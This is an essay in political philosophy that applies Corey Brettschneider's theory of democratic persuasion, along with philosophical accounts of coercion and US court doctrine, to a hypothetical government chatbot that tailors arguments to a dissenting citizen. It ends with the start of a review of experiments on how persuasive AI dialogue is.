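# Personalized AI Dialogue and the Line Between Persuasion and Coercion

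## How value democracy separates argument from coercion

Value democracy is a theory of free speech that the American political theorist Corey Brettschneider set out in a 2010 article, *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?*, and expanded into a book of the same name in 2012. He argues that a liberal state should not punish anyone for an opinion, even the opinion that some citizens deserve fewer rights than others. But the state should argue against that opinion and try to change the minds of people who hold it, which Brettschneider calls "democratic persuasion". He mostly had in mind court opinions, speeches, school lessons, monuments and public holidays. He did not discuss AI systems that can hold a separate conversation with every citizen, which are a rather different instrument.

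Suppose a government department runs a chatbot for civic education. Every week it starts a conversation with a dissenter from the state's view, a man who thinks that followers of one religion should lose the vote. The chatbot records his answers and uses them, along with whatever else the department knows about him, to select the arguments most likely to persuade him. It will keep trying for as long as he is unpersuaded. It is polite, tells him nothing false and never threatens him. He keeps his job, his own vote and his right to publish what he thinks. Value democracy clearly permits the state to argue with this man, and Brettschneider thinks the state has a duty to do so. But it is unclear whether the man is still free to reject the argument.

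### Arguing and punishing before Brettschneider

John Locke distinguished arguing with people from punishing them in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), in a passage that Brettschneider quotes in *Averting Two Dystopias*, the introduction to his 2012 book. Locke wrote that a magistrate may teach people and correct their errors by reason, as any good man may, but it is "one thing to persuade, another to command". His reason was partly practical. He thought penalties could make a man conform outwardly but could not make him believe. Arguments could, so the magistrate may "press with arguments" as much as he likes. Locke set no limit on how hard a magistrate could press, and there was little need for one in the seventeenth century.

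John Stuart Mill took a similar position in *On Liberty* (1859), where he allowed "remonstrating" with people, reasoning with them and persuading them, but not compelling them. As Brettschneider points out, Mill was thinking about what citizens may do to one another, and never worked out why a state might have a duty to persuade them too. Brettschneider's extension of the argument to the state is a bigger step than it looks, because a state can keep trying to persuade someone long after a neighbour would tire, and it may hold records on that person.

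### The problem of hateful views

Brettschneider arrived at value democracy by working on the problem of hate speech. Liberal democracies have dealt with hate speech in one of two ways, and he thinks both are wrong.

Most democracies ban the worst hate speech. Canada's Criminal Code outlaws the wilful promotion of hatred against an identifiable group, and the Canadian Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a teacher who had taught antisemitic views. Dutch prosecutors tried a sitting member of parliament, Geert Wilders, for inciting hatred against Muslims, but he was acquitted. Brettschneider calls defenders of such laws prohibitionists. The United States protects hateful opinions unless they amount to threats. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish people who burn a cross to intimidate a particular person, but not those who burn one at a rally that singles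 nobody out. Many defenders of the American approach also say that the state should not endorse any values at all. Brettschneider calls them neutralists.

Brettschneider objects to bans because they take away a decision that should belong to citizens. In an interview, Public Ethics Radio's *Corey Brettschneider on Hate Speech* (2012), he imagines a town meeting, an example he borrows from the free speech theorist Alexander Meiklejohn. The town must decide whether to build a bridge on its north or south side, and he stipulates that there are no good arguments for the south. The moderator therefore silences everyone who speaks for the south. The town gets the right bridge, but its people did not get to make up their own minds. Brettschneider argues that the ban fails to respect them as free and equal citizens because it leaves them unable to choose otherwise. He makes no prediction about what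 they would choose, and accepts that they might reach the same opinions with or without the ban.

Brettschneider objects to neutralism because the reasons for the right to free speech are not neutral. People have the right because they are free and equal citizens. When the Ku Klux Klan uses it to demand that Black Americans lose their equal standing, it attacks the principle that justifies its own right to speak. If the state protects the rally but doesn't say what it thinks of the Klan's message, citizens can't tell whether it objects.

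Brettschneider's *Averting Two Dystopias* describes two imaginary societies. In the Invasive State, police vehicles patrol the streets to monitor citizens, and prosecutors charge people for conversations hostile to equality, even those at home. The values behind the prosecutions may be good. In the Hateful Society, the law formally protects every right, but families teach girls that they are worth less than boys, employers pass over minority workers, and racism is common enough to keep its targets out of public life. The state may punish violence, but its neutrality forbids it to criticise the culture that produces it. Value democracy is supposed to avoid both outcomes by having the state protect hateful speech while arguing against it.

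The weekly chatbot partly resembles the Invasive State but lacks its defining feature, because it prosecutes nobody. It still reaches into one man's home and focuses on what he thinks there, which is a good part of what made the Invasive State unpleasant.

### Coercive power, expressive power and the definition of coercion

Brettschneider divides the state's powers in two so that it can both protect speech and criticise it. Coercive power sets legal limits and punishes people who cross them. Expressive power influences belief and behaviour by "speaking", which he defines broadly to include what the state teaches in its schools and what it funds. On the radio, he gave the example of a Holocaust memorial, which condemns the perpetrators and contradicts Holocaust deniers without arresting them. He also wanted the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets military funerals to protest against gay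 rights, to lose its non-profit status but keep its right to picket. Several critics deny that withdrawing money is merely expressive.

The distinction depends on what counts as coercion, which Brettschneider defines as the state threatening an individual or group with a sanction or punishment in order to prohibit an action, an expression or the holding of a belief. The threat is coercive even if it fails to deter, as when a burglar risks prison and steals anyway. Coercion can also be justified, as in laws against murder, and Brettschneider rejects what philosophers call a moralised definition, on which only unjustified pressure would count. In a footnote, he gives the simpler idea behind his definition, that an act is coercive when it attempts to deny someone a choice. His example is a fine for stopping in a red zone, which is meant to keep everyone from stopping there rather than to charge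 them for it. He argues that an offer of public money to groups that support equality is different, because a group can keep its views and go without the money.

Brettschneider's definition of coercion adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's. Billingham (2019), in *State Speech as a Response to Hate Speech*, notes that Nozick's coercer aims to keep a person from *choosing* to do something, whereas Brettschneider's aims to *prohibit* it. Brettschneider's definition is narrower. Under it, a state can work hard to get someone to give up a belief without coercing them, as long as it prohibits nothing.

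The chatbot therefore does not coerce anyone in Brettschneider's sense, because the department threatens no sanction and forbids no belief. Making the conversations longer, better informed or more frequent would not change this, since intensity is not part of his definition.

### The two limits

Brettschneider sets two limits on democratic persuasion, one on its targets and one on its methods. The state therefore may not say whatever it likes just because it avoids threats.

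Under the substance-based limit, the state may challenge only beliefs that are openly hostile to free and equal citizenship or that nobody could plausibly reconcile with it. Brettschneider confines this political ideal to people's equal standing as citizens, so it doesn't cover all of morality. Someone who never pays his share of the dinner bill is a bad friend, but that is not the state's concern. People who oppose affirmative action may be right or wrong, but the state should not condemn them, because they have a plausible interpretation of equality. The Klan has no such interpretation, and neither do white racists who say they only want equal treatment for whites. On this view, when the Senate considered Clarence Thomas for the Supreme Court, his sex life was off limits, but the allegation of sexual harassment was relevant because it bore on whether he regarded women as equals.

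The substance-based limit also rules out some omissions by the state. Under a rule that the Supreme Court upheld in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), clinics that took federal money could not tell patients about their right to an abortion. Brettschneider finds no coercion in the rule, but he thinks it failed the limit, since a state that hides people's rights from them is not treating them as free citizens. A department whose chatbot chose its facts to suit each listener would have to make sure it did not hide rights in this way. Apart from that concern, the state's argument with the man in the example is easy to justify under the limit, since he wants to take the vote away from other citizens because of their religion.

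Brettschneider words the means-based limit in more than one way. In the article, he first says that the state may not try to change citizens' views through "any method that violates fundamental rights", and names freedom of expression, conscience and association. He then says the state can stay within the limit by using its expressive rather than its coercive capacity, and defines coercion as a kind of threat. By the end of the passage, he has narrowed a ban on methods that violate rights to a ban on threats. *Averting Two Dystopias* words the limit narrowly from the start, saying that the state may not punish or coerce people for expressing views that dissent from democratic values.

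These rules differ because one can violate somebody's freedom of conscience without threatening him, for instance by drugging him, and it would be odd if value democracy permitted that. Brettschneider seems to agree, at least in the body of the book. Fox (2016), in *The Limits of Democratic Persuasion*, quotes him ruling out propaganda that avoids reasons and relies on mockery or character assassination, as well as "subconscious or subliminal methods". A subliminal message contains no threat, so if it is impermissible, the reason must lie in the wider wording or in the respect for citizens as free and equal that underlies it.

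Whether the department may use the chatbot depends almost entirely on which wording of the means-based limit one takes. If the limit is a ban on threats, the department has complied and may continue. If it is a ban on methods that violate fundamental rights, someone has to decide whether freedom of conscience includes protection from a tireless and well-briefed opponent, and Brettschneider offers little help with that question.

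### Free to reject, but not free from persuasion

Brettschneider writes that citizens "should be free to reject" the state's defence of equal citizenship, and that the state must not try to force them to accept it. If the point of protecting hateful opinions is that citizens should decide for themselves, a state that protected those opinions but made its own answer irresistible would defeat that purpose.

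*Averting Two Dystopias* argues that rights protect people against coercive interference but do not include a right "not to be persuaded by the state". Fox reports a similar remark from later in the book, that people may resist the state's attempt to change them but have no claim never to hear criticism. So the man with the weekly chatbot can complain only if he can no longer say no, not merely because the state has addressed him or hopes to persuade him.

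In democratic persuasion, the state is also supposed to persuade well, which means arguing for its values and not just reciting them. Brettschneider acknowledges that some of his favourite examples do not convince many people. He assumes that members of hate groups are not thinking analytically about the finer points of First Amendment doctrine. In his book, he concludes that a state choosing between expressing its values persuasively or unpersuasively should, all else being equal, opt for "forms of persuasion that are more convincing" (p. 91, quoted in Fox). He accepts emotion and rhetoric if the rhetoric is truthful and accompanied by reasons. Fox thinks this is far too permissive and proposes a third limit, based on autonomy.

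In 2012 the advice was fairly harmless, since for officials it meant giving better speeches. A department choosing today between a poster and the chatbot could cite the same sentence in favour of the chatbot, with some justification. Its best critics would reply that the advice applies only "all else being equal". Brettschneider would rather lose some effectiveness than violate rights. He says in *Averting Two Dystopias* that even if bans worked better than persuasion, the state should still prefer persuasion, because its legitimacy depends on treating citizens as free and equal. The advice to be convincing therefore applies only within the means-based limit and is no reason to stretch it. But nothing in value democracy counts against persuasive power as such, and officials who follow it will keep looking for more.

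### What his examples suggest

Most of Brettschneider's examples share some features that he never turns into rules. A monument or a public holiday is visible to everybody and carries the same message to the convinced egalitarian and the Klansman. People can also ignore the holiday, walk past the monument, or write to the newspaper to complain about either. A reader might infer that state persuasion must have these features, and that the theory was never meant to cover private, tailored, insistent speech.

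The text supports this unevenly, and most strongly on publicity. Brettschneider says that the state should criticise hateful views publicly, and he derives this duty from the older principle that secret laws are illegitimate. If citizens are entitled to know the law, he reasons, they are also entitled to know the reasons for their rights. But neither of his limits forbids an official from making the same case in private. On uniformity, he only suggests that when people hold some discriminatory opinions alongside decent ones, a general statement of the reasons for rights may be a better way to criticise the discriminatory opinions than direct confrontation. He presents this as a judgment about what suits the case, and a department with good data might judge differently.

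Ease of ignoring is the weakest of the three. Held, in *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?*, a review of the book, picks up his admission that court opinions "are not widely read", which is certainly one way for speech to be resistible. But he does not make it a condition, and Fox thinks the opposite is nearer the truth, since a state with statues, schools and holidays at its disposal can make its voice "all but impossible to ignore". (Brettschneider does consider the worry that state speech could overwhelm people, and is not much troubled by it.)

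Two of Brettschneider's own examples do not fit this pattern. One is Samuel Alito's Supreme Court confirmation hearing, where senators questioned him about his membership in a Princeton alumni group whose members had opposed admitting women and Black students. This was state speech directed at one man and based on his personal record, and he could hardly walk out if he wanted the job. Brettschneider approves of the questioning, though it took place in public and Alito could answer.

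The other example is the schoolroom, where the listeners are children and the law requires them to attend. Brettschneider sets conditions here that he does not set for monuments: teachers should reason with pupils, should not simply silence those who dissent, and should not make anyone pledge allegiance to the values being taught. He does not say so himself, but a natural reading is that being able to answer back matters more when people cannot leave.

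Brettschneider's examples probably shouldn't be given much weight. West (2014), in *Liberty, Equality, and State Responsibilities*, complains that it is truly difficult to tell what kinds of state speech Brettschneider has in mind, and Held is disappointed by how little he writes about how the state should express itself. His choice of monuments would be informative if he had thought hard about methods, but he seems mainly to have used examples of state speech that already existed.

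### The argument against the chatbot

A critic could nonetheless build a case against the department largely from Brettschneider's own work. He makes no such argument himself, so what follows is a reconstruction. Here, "personalized AI dialogue" means a two-way conversation in which an AI system adapts its arguments to one person, using that person's replies or data about them.

1. The state may change citizens' minds only by means that citizens can reject.
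2. Rejecting state speech requires being able to avoid it, to think about it alone, and to answer it.
3. Personalized AI dialogue, when a state runs it across a whole population, removes these abilities in practice.
4. So it is not permissible persuasion.
5. A further step: it is coercion.

Step 1 is close to what Brettschneider wrote, but the word "can" is ambiguous. It might mean only that the state does not penalize refusal. The man in the example can reject the chatbot's arguments in that sense, so the case against the department ends there. Or it might mean that he must be able to refuse in practice. Brettschneider's definition of coercion favours the first reading, but he uses the second when he discusses public money. He takes from John Rawls a distinction between having a liberty and that liberty being worth anything, and imagines a state library with exclusive control of certain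 rare books that a hate group wants. He says that refusing the group access would be equivalent to cutting off its free speech "coercively", although the librarian has threatened nobody. He adds that once people have the means to use their liberty, they also have the means to resist the state's inducements. So he does think, at least sometimes, that the freedom to resist takes resources. Step 2 extends this idea from money and books to time and attention.

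Step 2 is sensible if the three abilities can substitute for one another. A person who can walk away from a statue, for example, does not need a right of reply. If rejection always required all three abilities, the Martin Luther King monuments would have to come down, because nobody can meaningfully answer a statue.

This makes step 3 harder to establish, since the chatbot has to take away enough of the three at once, and on one of them it looks better than a monument because the man can answer it and it waits for his reply. The critic has to show that being able to answer is worth little to him, perhaps because the chatbot always has a reply ready and uses whatever he says to choose its next argument. The critic also has to show that he can't get away from it or find time to think between rounds, though a week is quite a long time to think. A good deal depends on details the department controls,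 such as whether people can turn the chatbot off and what happens to those who do. The rest depends on how strongly such conversations move people, which has to be tested by experiment.

Step 5 fails under Brettschneider's own definition of coercion because the department makes no threat. Defending it requires either adopting a different account of coercion or giving the library example more weight than the definition. Step 4 can still hold if Step 5 fails. A defender of value democracy could argue that the weekly chatbot is impermissible even though it coerces nobody, provided the means-based limit keeps Brettschneider's original, wider wording.

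## Whether pressure without a threat counts as coercion

Step 5 of the case against the chatbot, that personalized AI dialogue is coercion, is easier to defend under a few definitions of coercion than under Brettschneider's. Philosophers have proposed many, some much broader than his, but none of the main ones clearly makes argument coercive by itself.

### Nozick's six conditions

Most recent accounts descend from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a slightly simplified version of his analysis, with six conditions. P coerces Q if and only if:

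1. P wants to stop Q from choosing to do something.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim is that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do it.
6. Q holds back partly to make P less likely to bring about the consequence.

In the example, P is the department and Q is the man it argues with every week. The department wants to stop him from holding his opinion. Nozick wrote about actions, and people don't obviously choose their opinions, but that difference can be set aside here. The first two conditions hold. The third does not, because the chatbot tells the man that his opinion is unjust but never that the department will do anything to him if he keeps it. The sixth condition also fails, because if he changes his mind, he does so because he now thinks he was wrong.

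The schedule could introduce a threat, though. The chatbot will keep starting conversations until he agrees. If the department tells him this, and he finds the conversations unpleasant enough, the department has attached an unwelcome consequence to disagreement. He may say he has changed his mind just to end them. That looks like coercion on a small scale, but it has changed only what he says and not what he believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry excludes "wheedling" from coercion by stipulation, and most people would probably call this pestering. The department could avoid the problem by letting him stop the conversations without agreeing.

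Nozick's fifth condition means that coercion has to succeed. Most philosophers accept this, but Brettschneider drops the condition, which seems right for judging a policy. If a department threatened a million people and half of them defied the threat, it would be odd to say that the department had acted coercively only towards the other half.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Threats and offers have the same form. A robber will hurt a woman unless she hands over her purse, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless she pays for it. The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the result of refusing with some baseline. Refusing the robber leaves her worse off than normal, while refusing the travel agent leaves her where she was.

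Nozick saw that "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. He imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer by the first baseline and a threat by the second, and "threat" is surely the better description. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, whose *Coercion* (1987) became the standard treatment, relied on the moral baseline. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if that person both has no reasonable choice but to give in and would be left worse off than he ought to be by refusing, usually because the proposer would violate his rights.

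Both parts of Wertheimer's test require a proposal, and a chatbot that only argues makes none. If the man has a right to be left alone at home, the department violates it every week. That may be a serious wrong, but the department is not threatening to violate the right if he doesn't agree.

Harry Frankfurt's account is more promising for a critic who objects to persuasive strength. Frankfurt held that a coercive threat arouses a desire so powerful that it moves the victim whether or not he considers it reasonable to comply. On that view, some very tempting offers might coerce too. The same follows from Joel Feinberg's account, which measures how much pressure a person feels. But Frankfurt's victim acts regardless of what he thinks is reasonable, while a man who loses an argument changes his view of what is reasonable and acts on that. So even if an irresistible bribe can coerce, it doesn't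 follow that an irresistible argument can. A chatbot that moved him against his own judgment would have to be doing something besides arguing.

### The power to enforce

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, thinks that philosophers since Nozick have paid too much attention to the pressure on victims and too little to the power of coercers. He revives an older view that coercing someone means using a power to determine what he will or will not do, typically through force, violence or the threat of them. Handcuffs and prison cells are central cases of coercion for Anderson, but Nozick's analysis excludes them because they do not work through the victim's choice. Anderson also thinks that a law against murder is coercive even if the people who obey it would never have killed anyone.

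Anderson takes a useful test from J. R. Lucas, who wrote in 1966 that force is what happens to a man however recalcitrant, or "bloody-minded", he may be. A cell holds even a bloody-minded man, but an argument works only if he follows and accepts it. Anderson's open-ended list of coercive powers includes drugging people and depriving them of food, and he suggests adding exclusion from the banking system. All of these let one person stop another from doing a great many things. An AI system that won every argument would not stop the bloody-minded man from doing anything, so Anderson's account gives the critic less support than Frankfurt's does.

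It matters that the chatbot belongs to the state. Some people might hold that the state is so much stronger than any citizen that all its deliberate attempts to influence him are coercive. Billingham considers this view too strong, since it would condemn every form of democratic persuasion. Anderson's more careful position is that a large man and a small woman can deal with each other as equals while he gives her meaningful assurances that he will not use his strength. Anderson adds that bluffs work only because people like the bluffer have carried out such threats before. Government departments have carried out threats too, so a department may need to tell people clearly that nothing will happen if they ignore its message, and then make sure that this is true.

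### One will under another

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), also defines coercion in terms of threats, but he explains more fully why it is bad. An autonomous person is part author of his own life, which requires adequate mental abilities, a decent range of options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. Coercion reduces his options, whereas manipulation distorts how he chooses among them. Both subject his will to someone else's. The chatbot takes no option away from the man, so if it damages his independence, it must do so by manipulation, which would be a serious complaint but a different one from step 5.

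Michael Garnett (2018) comes closer to step 5. He holds that coercion is bad for people because it puts their will under someone else's control, and that some offers can do this too. Gideon Yaffe (2003), in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, describes how such control works. Coercers produce compliance and "also track" it. They rarely care which particular harm they threaten, and will switch to whatever makes the victim comply.

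This comes uncomfortably close to describing the chatbot, which selects whichever argument is most likely to work on this man. If step 5 is false, adapting a threat to its victim must differ in some way from adapting an argument to its listener.

### Whether an argument can force a belief

Nozick suggested that the difference between argument and coercion is small. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he complained that philosophy is practiced as a "coercive activity" (quoted in Schmidtz, *Robert Nozick*, 2002). A strong argument, he wrote, "forces someone to a belief", whether or not he wants to believe it. Nozick considered the penalty for resisting weak, because a listener who doesn't mind being called "irrational" may "skip away happily" with his old opinion. He then wondered whether philosophers needed arguments so powerful that anyone who refused the conclusion would die of reverberations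 in the brain.

Reason's *Explaining Nozick* (1982) advised readers who took the comparison of philosophical argument to coercion for a joke or an analogy to look at Nozick's 1969 essay, with its "rather encompassing notion of coercion". But the essay doesn't support the comparison, because its third condition requires the coercer to announce something that he will bring about himself. A philosopher who points out a contradiction in someone's beliefs didn't create it. If he also sneers, the sneer is a small penalty, but then the coercion comes from the sneer rather than the argument. Schmidtz sees "a grain of truth in the caricature" and reads it, probably rightly, as part of Nozick's plea for a less combative way of doing philosophy.

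The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas used the same metaphor to praise argument. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) describes a discussion in which the "unforced force of the better argument" alone determines whether people answer yes or no. He contrasts this with strategic action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains that people who act strategically get others to cooperate by appealing to their desires and fears, for instance with a promise or a threat. In communicative action, people cooperate because they agree that the goal is reasonable.

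The department's conversations fall short of Habermas's ideal. He expects participants to be willing to revise how they see themselves and others, but the department settled on its conclusion before it contacted anyone. Barristers and election campaigners fall short in the same way, and this does not make them coercive.

Habermas's phrase captures something that Nozick's joke leaves out: the force of a threat depends on the person who makes it in a way that the force of evidence does not. The robber's victim has a reason to hand over her purse only because the robber has decided to give her one, and it disappears if he loses interest. Suppose the chatbot points out that followers of the religion the man dislikes pay the same taxes as he does, and asks why they alone should have no say in how the state spends them. If that is a good reason to let them vote, it will still be one after the department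 closes. The man can check the facts, and he could have heard the same point from a neighbour. He may find that he cannot help agreeing, but people standing in the rain cannot help believing that it is raining, and nobody considers them unfree because of it.

So a coercer creates new reasons to suit his victim, while an honest arguer looks for existing reasons that the listener will recognise. This fits well with the definition of rational persuasion that McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, takes from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. On that definition, the speaker intentionally changes a listener's attitude only by giving him reasons, and the listener changes it because he recognises some of them. However, the department controls which reasons the man hears, and it could have instructed the same chatbot to argue the opposite. If that makes the conversation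 dishonest, it may be manipulative, but the department still has not coerced him.

The difference also affects what the man is responsible for afterwards. Kiener notes in *Coercion* that coercion invalidates consent and normally excuses wrongdoing, at least in part. Nobody should hold the man to a statement renouncing his views if he signed it to keep his job, but he would have no such excuse if he signed it because he had lost the argument.

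### Five ways to run the chatbot

Whether the department coerces anyone therefore depends on what it attaches to the conversation. If the man opens the chatbot himself and can close it when he likes, he isn't coerced on any account of coercion. The only complication comes from cases like one of David Zimmerman's, in which an employer offers a destitute man on an island work for a pittance, but also stops him from leaving for somewhere better. Zimmerman thinks the offer is coercive because the employer is keeping the islander's alternatives bad. A department would be doing something similar if it closed its offices so that people could renew a driving licence only through a chatbot that also argued politics. The man would still open the chatbot himself, but that would be weak evidence that he wasn't coerced.

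A chatbot that messages him unasked is more intrusive, but there is still no threat as long as ignoring it has no bad consequences and he knows that. Making sure he knows is harder than it sounds, because most people learn early that it is unwise to ignore letters from the government. Some will reply out of fear, even though the department never meant to frighten them.

Now suppose the department pays unemployment benefit only to people who have sat through a twenty-minute conversation. Whether this is a threat depends on the baseline. If the man already has a right to the money, withholding it would leave him worse off than he ought to be. If the money is a new bonus that the state owes nobody, the department is making an offer. When he has a right to the money and his rent is due on Friday, the condition meets both parts of Wertheimer's test. Brettschneider's defence of conditional grants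 to groups does not help the department much. Billingham reports that Brettschneider accepts that taxing individuals differently for their viewpoints would be coercive, and a claimant's benefit seems closer to his tax bill than to a club's grant. But the department still pays the man if he is as bigoted after the conversation as before it, so it has coerced him into listening but not into believing anything.

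A chatbot that logs refusals in a state file is harder to classify, because a file is not itself a penalty. The logging becomes a threat when the man has reason to think that someone who decides on jobs, licences or benefits will read the file, even if he is wrong. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Nozick's essay, lists two of his reasons for separating coercion from unfreedom. A person who doesn't know that the police will catch and punish him is unfree to rob a bank, but nobody has coerced him. A successful bluff coerces its victim, although he was free to refuse all along. A secret file that later lost the man a job would therefore make him less free without coercing him. The department could also coerce him by letting him believe in a file that did not exist.

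The pressure also depends on what the file records. A record that he declined to talk pressures him to listen, while a record that he talked and remained opposed pressures him to believe, or at least to say that he does. On the republican view of freedom associated with Philip Pettit, the file might make him unfree even if nobody ever opened it, because he would have to stay in favour with officials who could use it against him.

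Compulsory school lessons are the most familiar of the five cases, and the law does coerce somebody, often the parents. Lever (2015), in *Democratic Equality and Freedom of Religion*, doubts that schooling fits Brettschneider's division. Some governments compel attendance to produce educated citizens, which she calls frankly coercive. Others may do it to protect families who want an education that their religion or social group would deny them, and for these families the compulsion is incidental. Lever adds that governments also change what people believe by creating new options, which lead to new desires.

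She is right that coercion and persuasion do not cover everything a state does to people's opinions, but the distinction still helps in judging the details of a lesson. If an AI tutor teaches a class about equal citizenship, the law already requires the pupils to attend. Marking them on whether they agree with the argument puts extra pressure on their beliefs, while marking them on how well they understand it does not.

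### Proast's reply to Locke

Locke's argument that penalties cannot produce belief did not rule out using them to make people listen. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, made this objection in 1690. He agreed that force cannot convince anyone directly, but thought it could do so "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider arguments that they would otherwise ignore.

The department's rule about unemployment benefit follows Proast's plan quite closely. In his day the plan had a practical weakness, since a dissenter forced by law to attend church could ignore the sermon. A conversation that waits for answers and responds to them is harder to ignore. If such conversations also persuade well, a little force at the start could change many minds. A rule against coercing belief would not prevent this, because the department penalises nobody for their beliefs.

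Under Nozick's conditions, the department did not coerce the man into his new belief, because he did not adopt it to avoid a penalty. Similarly, if someone drags a student into a lecture and a proof convinces her, she can object to being dragged there but not to being convinced by the proof. Proponents of value democracy could still object to the compulsion, and an official who wants to require such conversations would have to justify it separately from the argument.

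Locke replied to Proast that the penalties would fall on dissenters who had thought hard about religion and spare conformists who had never thought about it. By the same reasoning, a department that only wanted people to consider the case for equal citizenship would send convinced egalitarians to the chatbot as well.

He also objected that a magistrate cannot see whether someone has considered the arguments. The magistrate is likely to treat continued dissent as proof that the dissenter has not, and to keep punishing him until he conforms. The department could unintentionally do something similar. Paying the man after twenty minutes, whatever he thinks, compels him only to listen. But if the department pays him only once the system rates him as having "engaged seriously", and the system wrongly counts stubbornness as a lack of engagement, he may have to agree in order to pay his rent.

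### Older doubts about the split

Several critics thought Brettschneider's line between coercion and persuasion was unsound for reasons unrelated to AI. Alexander (2017), in *Brettschneider and ‘democratic persuasion’*, objects that the state pays for its speech with taxes, which it collects by coercion and which leave dissenters less money to promote their own views. He cites Supreme Court decisions against schemes that force people to fund speech they disagree with.

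Those decisions do not settle the matter, because the Court held in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005) that people have no general First Amendment right to avoid funding the government's own speech. The argument would also apply to roads and courts, which taxes fund in the same way, and the man's tax bill is the same whether or not the chatbot convinces him. The cost is also unlikely to be what is wrong with the chatbot. If AI makes each conversation cheap, the department might spend less of his tax money on arguing with him every week than on building a monument.

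Alexander's argument about subsidies is stronger. Bob Jones University lost its tax exemption for banning interracial dating, and whether the state withdrew a subsidy or imposed a penalty depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the worst treatment the state could lawfully give everyone, a state that could tax all groups at 95% could tax only illiberal groups at that rate and call everyone else's lower rate a subsidy. Brettschneider replies that hate groups have a right to the resources they need for advocacy, so if other groups may hold rallies that impose costs on the public, hate groups must be allowed to as well. Alexander finds this inconsistent with what Brettschneider says about tax exemptions. A department could relabel its claimants' benefit in the same way, as a reward for those who listen.

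Billingham's argument about tax exemptions leads to a similar conclusion. Brettschneider says that threatening to withdraw a group's exemption is not coercive, because the group may keep its views and pay the tax. Billingham replies that a driver may likewise park in a restricted area and pay the fine. Brettschneider's footnote on red zones doesn't answer this objection, because a state that threatens to withdraw a group's exemption also wants the group to stop doing something.

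Brettschneider has other replies, but Billingham thinks he concedes too much in making them. One is that people commonly regard taxing individuals for their views as coercive. A group about to lose its exemption would probably say the same about its own case. In another reply, Brettschneider admits that sacking a state employee for hateful views seems coercive, but permits it because it does not violate the employee's rights. Billingham points out that either the means-based limit then allows some coercion, or "coercion" just means pressure that violates rights, which is the moralised definition Brettschneider rejects. Billingham concludes that Brettschneider must give up either the limit or some of his more effective methods.

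This is a strong objection to using money in democratic persuasion, but a weak one to using speech. Billingham accepts that pure state speech does not necessarily seem coercive. In a footnote, he raises the possibility that official condemnation is a "symbolic sanction", but takes no side. John Stuart Mill might have been more sympathetic, since he wrote of "the moral coercion of public opinion" and thought that stigma could be as effective as law. If stigma can coerce, the chatbot is less coercive than a speech that denounces the man by name, because nobody else hears what the chatbot tells him.

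### What American courts look for

American courts also have to distinguish persuasion from coercion when officials pressure private companies to suppress speech that the government itself could not ban. They decide mainly by looking for a threat.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" from public officers.

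In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that the allegation was enough for the case to proceed. It asked whether her conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood to convey a threat of adverse government action aimed at punishing or suppressing speech. Relevant factors included her words and tone, her authority over the insurer, whether the insurer perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. Like the philosophers who argue that offers can coerce, the justices thought an inducement could be coercive. But they said officials may criticise views forcefully and try to persuade others to follow their lead.

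*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) might have extended the law to cover pressure without a threat. The plaintiffs objected to the Biden administration's efforts to get social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The appeals court had found that officials probably coerced the companies or "significantly encouraged" them, and significant encouragement does not require a threat. The Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs had not shown standing to sue, so it never decided whether the government had violated the First Amendment.

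Courts have good reasons to look for threats and ignore persuasive strength. A court can check a letter for a threat more easily than it can measure how convincing the letter was. If strength counted against officials, the law would penalise them for having good arguments. The doctrine developed to stop the government from silencing third parties through booksellers and insurers. A chatbot that tries to change one man's mind silences nobody, so lawyers could apply these cases to it only by analogy. On that analogy, the department would be in legal trouble only if it went beyond argument and hinted at consequences.

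Schiller (2025), in *Covert Coercion*, argues that this protection is incomplete. The government speech doctrine lets the state take sides when it speaks for itself, and the doctrine's defenders rely partly on voters to punish abuses. Schiller thinks this check fails when voters do not know that the government is speaking and the listener cannot tell persuasion from coercion.

Her main examples are social media companies and other organisations that can pay lawyers. Private conversations with citizens fit her description at least as well, and the citizens would be less able to complain. If the chatbot told one person in ten thousand something that sounded like a threat, that person would have to recognise it, keep a copy and find a lawyer before any court could consider what it meant.

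## How strongly AI dialogue changes minds

Being persuasive does not make an argument coercive, but an argument might be so strong that people cannot reject it in practice. This is roughly what the chatbot's critic claims in step 3. The man in the example would have little to complain about if talking to an AI system barely moved anyone. Experiments on tens of thousands of people suggest that these conversations shift opinions more than skilled human persuaders can, at least by text. Most of the shift fades within months.

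Political persuasion usually achieves very little. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders. It reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants across 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, committing to a design and a main analysis before collecting any data.

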